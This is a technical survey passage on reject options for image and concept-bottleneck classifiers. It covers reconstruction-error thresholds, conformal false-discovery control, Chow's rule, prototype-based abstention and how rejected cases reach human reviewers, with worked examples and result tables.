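A threshold set by percentile ignores how large the errors on unfamiliar images are. *C2AE* (Oza and Patel, 2019) estimates those errors without collecting any unfamiliar images. The network first learns to classify, and its encoder then stays fixed while a decoder learns to redraw each image from its code and a class label. The decoder is trained to reproduce the original when given the correct class and to draw some other training image when given a wrong one, which produces a large error. Oza and Patel substitute these wrong-class errors for the errors on unfamiliar images, since an unfamiliar image matches none of the classes. On photographs of house numbers, the substitute errors were distributed similarly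 to the real ones.

The decoder redraws each new image once for every class. The network abstains if even the smallest reconstruction error is above the threshold.

The best threshold lies where the largest correct-class errors overlap with the smallest wrong-class errors. Both are rare, so counting them directly gives unreliable estimates. Oza and Patel instead fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for values beyond a high cut-off, to the upper end of the correct-class errors and the lower end of the wrong-class errors. They then choose the t that minimises

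(1 − p_u) × P(correct-class error > t) + p_u × P(wrong-class error < t)

Here p_u is the share of future inputs that will be unfamiliar. The developer has to guess it, and a higher guess lowers the threshold.

A developer could adapt this to a swapping network, whose decoder can draw a picture from any code. For each familiar image, they would compute the error of the correct picture and the errors of pictures with one wrong concept, such as a green triangle instead of a blue one. A threshold between the two would work for detecting wrong colours and shapes. It might be too high to detect a white spot, which can affect fewer pixels than any wrong concept.

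### An example with 10,000 inputs

Suppose a network processes 10,000 inputs, of which 200 are unfamiliar. Its threshold rejects 5% of the familiar inputs and 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network abstains | 490 | 120 | 610 |
| Network gives a prediction | 9,310 | 80 | 9,390 |
| Total | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |

The network rejects 610 inputs, but only 120 of them are unfamiliar, so about four out of five rejections are false. Most of a human checker's rejections are also false when errors are rare. The network still gives predictions for 80 unfamiliar inputs.

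When the inputs arrive in a batch, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can control this share directly. It sorts the p-values of all m inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kq/m, and rejects the k inputs with the smallest p-values. On average, at most a share q of the rejections are false. Bates and colleagues prove that this still holds for conformal p-values, even though they all depend on the same calibration set.

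The procedure needs many calibration images. Suppose the developer wants at most 10% false rejections among the 10,000 inputs. With 99 calibration images, no p-value can be below 0.01, so the procedure rejects nothing unless at least 1,000 inputs reach that minimum. To reject 120 inputs, it would need p-values of 0.0012 or less and therefore at least 833 calibration images. The errors on those 120 inputs would have to be larger than nearly all the errors on familiar images.

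Whether the original threshold is worth using depends on how much worse a wrong prediction is than a review. The threshold results in 570 mistakes (490 false rejections and 80 missed inputs), whereas never abstaining would result in only 200. Never abstaining is therefore better by Oza and Patel's criterion, which counts both kinds of mistake equally. But a false rejection usually takes a few seconds of someone's time, while a wrong prediction may be expensive. If every prediction for an unfamiliar input is wrong, the 610 reviews can prevent 120 wrong predictions, or about one for every five reviews. The threshold is then worth using if a wrong prediction is more than about five times as bad as a review.

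### Familiarity and the risk of error

Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who analysed it in 1970, uses these costs for each input separately. The classifier abstains when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of abstaining. If p_max is the probability that its best answer is correct, it abstains when

(1 − p_max) × cost of an error > cost of abstaining

If an error costs ten times as much as a review, the classifier should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10%.

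Chow's rule abstains when a prediction is too likely to be wrong, whereas a threshold on reconstruction error abstains when the input is too unfamiliar. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls these ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. An image halfway between a circle and a pentagon is ambiguous. The decoder can draw either shape with little error, so the threshold accepts the prediction, while Chow's rule abstains because the chance of a mistake is nearly 50%. A half-circle is novel. Its reconstruction error is large, so the threshold rejects it, but a network might still give "circle" a probability of 99%, in which case Chow's rule would accept the prediction.

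With the true probabilities, Chow's rule would reject the half-circle too, because "circle" is certainly wrong. Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2018) note in *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* that these probabilities are generally unknown in practice. A network's estimates of them are least reliable on inputs unlike its training data, so a careful developer would want both kinds of test.

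The prototype classifiers that Fischer and colleagues study use a score that responds to both problems. The score is (d₂ − d₁)/(d₂ + d₁), where d₁ is the distance to the nearest prototype and d₂ is the distance to the nearest prototype of another class. Distances of 1 and 9 give 0.8, a confident prediction. Distances of 4 and 5 give 0.11 because the input is almost equally close to two classes. Distances of 100 and 108 give 0.04 because the input is far from everything, although the gap is 8, as in the first case. A reader can't tell from a low score alone which problem caused it.

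Fischer and colleagues compare a single threshold for all inputs with a separate threshold for each prototype. A single threshold works well only if a given score means the same thing for every input. Separate thresholds helped simple prototype classifiers considerably and more advanced ones less. They would probably help a swapping network that uses pixel error, since variation in shade adds more error to large objects than to small ones. With a single threshold, nearly all the false rejections could be of large objects. Separate thresholds for the 32 combinations of shape, colour and size in the data of Stammer and colleagues would spread them more evenly, but each combination would need at least 19 calibration images of its own for a limit of 0.05, or 608 in total.

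### Two tests for each image

In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) tested a combination of reconstruction error and distance to prototypes on a concept model. A GlanceNet is a variational autoencoder in which every class has a prototype, the centre of the region where the encoder should place images of that class. Some entries of the encoder's code for an image represent named concepts and determine the label, while others only help the decoder.

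After training, the network sets two kinds of threshold. The reconstruction threshold is the error that 95% of the training images do not exceed. The distance threshold for each class is the radius around its prototype that contains 95% of that class's training images. The network rejects a new image if its reconstruction error is too large or if its code lies outside the radius of every class. Each test can reject up to 5% of the training images, so together they can reject up to 10%. New images of familiar classes could be rejected more often, because the thresholds come from images the network has already learned to reconstruct.

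Combining the distance and reconstruction tests can be useful. In a network trained only on the digits 4 and 5, for example, a 3 failed the distance test and an 8 failed the reconstruction test. The code of the 8 was close to a prototype, but the decoder could not draw an 8.

The aim was to prevent concept leakage, in which concept scores carry information about things they are not supposed to represent. The experiment trained models on 4s and 5s and then gave them all the other digits. A second classifier used the scores for "4" and "5" to predict whether each of these digits was even or odd. If the scores represented only whether a digit was a 4 or a 5, the classifier should do no better than guessing. The measure of leakage was twice the difference between the classifier's accuracy and 50%, so guessing gives 0% and perfect accuracy gives 100%.

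An ordinary concept bottleneck model had a leakage of about 28%, which corresponds to 64% accuracy. The GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the unfamiliar digits and had a leakage of about 2%, compared with about 30% without the rejection step.

The rejection rate is more informative than the leakage figure. The experiment replaced the answer for every rejected image with a random guess. If the remaining 15% of images leaked as much as before, this alone would reduce leakage from 30% to about 4.5%. The low figure therefore mostly reflects how many images the network rejected, and the concept scores did not leak less.

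A second experiment used dSprites, a collection of simple white shapes on a black background. The models learned from shapes in nearly the same position and were then tested on shapes elsewhere. Leakage of position was 80% for the ordinary model and 98% for the GlanceNet without rejection. With rejection it was negligible, because the reconstruction threshold caught almost all the moved shapes. This is a favourable case for reconstruction error, since moving a shape changes many pixels. It also shows that the test can reject harmless changes, since position may not matter to a user who only wants to know whether a shape is a square.

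A network can also abstain without a decoder. The classifier *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) gives each prototype a score between 0 and 1 for its presence in the image. The score of a class is the sum of the prototype scores, each multiplied by a non-negative weight. If no relevant prototype is present, every class scores near zero and the network abstains. Nauta and colleagues set a threshold for each class so that the network accepted 95% of familiar images, then measured how many unfamiliar images it accepted.

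| Network trained on | Cats and dogs accepted | Birds accepted | Cars accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | – | 12.9% | 0.9% |
| Birds | 8.1% | – | 1.1% |
| Cars | 5.6% | 7.8% | – |

These are good results, although the unfamiliar images came from entirely different subjects. By contrast, Baniecki and Biecek's medical prototype networks never abstained on photographs of birds. A network that can abstain evidently won't always do so when it should, so developers have to measure abstention for each network.

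### Which concept is in doubt

A swapping network that rejects an image because of its reconstruction error bases that decision on one number for the whole picture. An error of 100 could come from a wrong colour, if 1,000 pixels each differ by about 0.32 in one channel, or from a wrong outline, if 100 pixels differ by 1. The shape, colour and size of an object affect the same pixels, so the summed error does not show which concept is doubtful. Marking the differences on the image would help, since a wrong colour affects the inside of an object and a wrong shape affects its edge, but someone would still have to interpret the marks.

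The decoder could also be used more systematically, much as Oza and Patel try every class. After computing the error of the predicted code, the network could try the other slots in each category, one change at a time, and compute the error again. With three categories of six slots each, this takes 15 extra pictures. Suppose the network codes a blue triangle as green and the error is 1,000. If switching the colour to blue reduces the error to 5, the colour was probably wrong. For a half-circle, no single change would reduce the error to a normal level, which suggests that the network has no suitable slot. Nobody appears to have tested this method, and it would still miss concepts that affect few pixels.

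Other concept models avoid the problem by estimating uncertainty for each concept. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025) gives every class a prototype of ones and zeros, which mark the concepts that should be present or absent. The distance from an image to a class is the sum of the differences between the image's concept scores and the class's prototype. In an example with eight concepts, the total distance is 1.4. A concept that should be absent but scores 0.5 adds 0.5 to this total, and one that should be present but scores 0.7 adds 0.3. A reviewer can therefore see which concepts fit the class badly.

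Zhang and colleagues' system uses a conformal threshold on this distance. It returns every class within the threshold and abstains if there are none. At the chosen setting, the returned classes should include the correct one at least 95% of the time, so the system should abstain on no more than about 5% of familiar images. The table gives the results for birds, skin lesions and everyday objects.

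| Data set | Correct when forced to give one label | Abstentions | Average number of labels when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 76.0% | 53.3% | 1 |
| Skin lesions (Derm7pt) | 64.8% | 0% | 3.38 |
| Everyday objects (RIVAL10) | 99.0% | 5.4% | 1 |

The results for the objects were as expected, but the guarantee clearly failed for the birds. Zhang and colleagues link the many abstentions to the network's much lower accuracy on test photographs than on training photographs. The calibration images were therefore probably not exchangeable with the test images, perhaps because the concept network had already trained on the calibration images. Calibration needs data that the network has not trained on. On skin lesions, the system never abstained but returned more than three of the five possible diagnoses on average, which leaves most of the decision to the doctor.

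### Asking a person about one concept

An uncertain concept can also be a reason to ask a specific question. In *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards*, Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024) describe a system that first estimates the probability q_k that each concept k is present. It then averages the label prediction over all possible combinations of concepts, weighted by their probabilities:

f(q) = Σ_c f(c) Πₖ q_k^(c_k) (1 − q_k)^(1 − c_k)

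Each combination c is a list of ones and zeros, and f(c) is the probability of the label given that combination. The system abstains if the result is neither high enough nor low enough. Its probabilities are calibrated if events with a stated probability of 90% happen 90% of the time. If they are, requiring 95% confidence ensures at least 95% of its answers are correct. Like Chow's rule, this controls the risk of error.

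When the system abstains, it can ask a person to confirm the concept most likely to settle the matter. It scores each concept by

q_k(1 − q_k) × (f if the concept is present − f if it is absent)²

Suppose a system is uncertain whether a skin lesion is a melanoma and gives two concepts a probability of 0.5 each. The probability of melanoma would become 0.9 if the first concept were confirmed present and 0.3 if it were confirmed absent, so that concept's score is 0.25 × 0.6² = 0.09. For the second concept, the probabilities would be 0.62 and 0.58, so its score is 0.25 × 0.04² = 0.0004. The system should request confirmation of the first concept, even though it is equally uncertain about both.

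Joren and colleagues measured coverage, the share of inputs the system answers. The table shows the results for recognising flycatchers, a group of birds, at a required confidence of 95%.

| Label prediction uses concept probabilities | Concepts confirmed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | 26.9% |
| No | Random selection | 46.2% |
| Yes | Random selection | 63.5% |
| Yes | Most useful ones | 84.6% |

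The rows with confirmation used a budget of 20%. Choosing the most useful questions clearly helped here, but not on every task. On one skin-cancer task at the same confidence, coverage was 0% with the most useful questions and 6.1% when a simpler system asked random ones. The experiment took the answers from the recorded labels and treated them as always correct. Real reviewers would make mistakes, and a wrong confirmation could turn an abstention into a confident error.

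Joren and colleagues warn that abstention may also increase differences between groups of people, for instance if a medical system answers far less often for one group than for another. Overall coverage would not show this.

### Explanations with fewer wrong concepts

Uncertainty about individual concepts matters even when the final label is correct, because a doctor may rely on the explanation. *ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, November 2026) addresses this with a system that runs the concept network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much each concept's score varies. If the variation exceeds a threshold, the system abstains on that concept but can still use the others.

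ReCAP then looks at one concept at a time, choosing the one that best separates cases with different diagnoses. It treats abstention as a possible answer, so it tends to avoid concepts on which the network would probably abstain. It stops when the diagnosis is sufficiently certain, then removes any concepts that made no difference.

On five sets of medical images, 27.1% of the best previous method's correct diagnoses relied on at least one wrong concept. ReCAP reduced this to 9.6%. Average diagnostic accuracy rose from 83.8% to 85.8%, and the number of concepts in an explanation fell from 4.7 to 2.0.

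Abstention probably explains only part of the improvement. An explanation with fewer concepts has fewer chances to contain a mistake. If each concept had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 23% of five-concept explanations would contain an error, compared with 10% of two-concept explanations. In a simulation by Nahiduzzaman and colleagues, 91.3% of ReCAP's explanations had no wrong concepts with abstention, compared with 91.0% without it. On the real images, two earlier methods that also used uncertainty were less reliable than the best method that did not. However, ReCAP remained more reliable on blood-cell images when all methods used the same number of concepts, so its choice of concepts matters as well as their number.

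### Confidence that hides unfamiliarity

All the methods that rely on concept probabilities can fail when an input is unfamiliar. ConceptTime, another system from November 2026, shows why. It divides time series, such as movement data from smartphones, into segments and assigns them to concept prototypes by distance (Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues, 2026, *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*). A softmax converts the distances into probabilities, which removes the information about how far away the prototypes are. At a temperature of 1, distances of 1 and 3 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Distances of 101 and 103 give the same probabilities, although the segment is far from both prototypes.

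ConceptTime therefore keeps the distance d_j from each segment j to its nearest prototype and calculates a familiarity score:

F(x) = exp(−(1/(Kτ)) Σⱼ d_j)

K is the number of segments and τ is a typical distance in the training data. Abeywickrama and colleagues added noise to smartphone recordings and tested whether this score could separate them from normal ones. Its AUROC rose from 86.4% with the weakest noise to 99.2% with the strongest. Using the classifier's highest class probability as the score gave an AUROC near 50%, about the same as guessing. Scores based on the prototypes of two other systems also stayed near 50%, so a score that keeps the distance can still fail to detect noise. AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, so a developer would still have to choose one.

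A swapping network loses the same information. Its first softmax depends only on the differences between the scores for the six slots, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. A user who wanted to abstain on single concepts could use the similarities to detect a close choice between "circle" and "pentagon", but not to detect a half-circle. For that, they could use an outlier score like the one in PCX, computed on the read-out vectors separately for each category.

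### What the reviewer receives

When the system abstains, it has to pass at least the original image to a person. The reviewer's job is easier if the system also gives a reason, such as an uncertain colour or an unusually large reconstruction error, because these call for different responses. An uncertain colour needs only a quick answer, while a large error caused by an unfamiliar shape may require a new slot. Showing the reconstruction can help explain the problem, but it could also influence how the reviewer reads the image.

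Some systems abstain only from explaining and still predict a label. *Learn to explain yourself, when you can* (Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso, 2022) trains a network to predict the label both through concepts and directly. If the highest concept probability is below 0.75, the network withholds the concepts and gives the direct label. The system can therefore still give answers when concept labels are scarce, but the user has nothing to check the label against when the concepts are withheld. Because the test uses only the highest probability, one confident concept is also enough for the network to show an explanation whose other concepts are doubtful.

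In the example with 10,000 inputs, the reviewer would see 610 images, 490 of them familiar. Many would have correct predictions, so the reviewer might get used to approving them and overlook some of the 120 unfamiliar ones. The experiments with prototypes showed that it is uncertain how well people detect errors under such conditions.

The reviewer would not see most of the confident mistakes on familiar inputs. Suppose the network gets 300 of the 9,800 familiar inputs wrong, and that these have the same distribution of reconstruction errors as the rest. The threshold would send 5% of them, or 15, to the reviewer and let 285 through. With the 80 unfamiliar inputs that also get through, 365 of the network's 9,390 predictions would be wrong, or 3.9%, compared with 5% without abstention. Even a perfect reviewer could not lower the 3.9%, because the reviewer does not see these predictions.

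A swapping network might do somewhat better, since a wrong colour or shape usually increases its reconstruction error. It would not help with a confounder that accompanies the concept as it usually does, because neither the error nor the concept probabilities would give a reason to abstain. To find such faults, someone has to check accepted predictions too. A random sample of 200 from the 9,390 would contain about eight wrong predictions on average, which might be enough to notice a pattern if they had the same cause.
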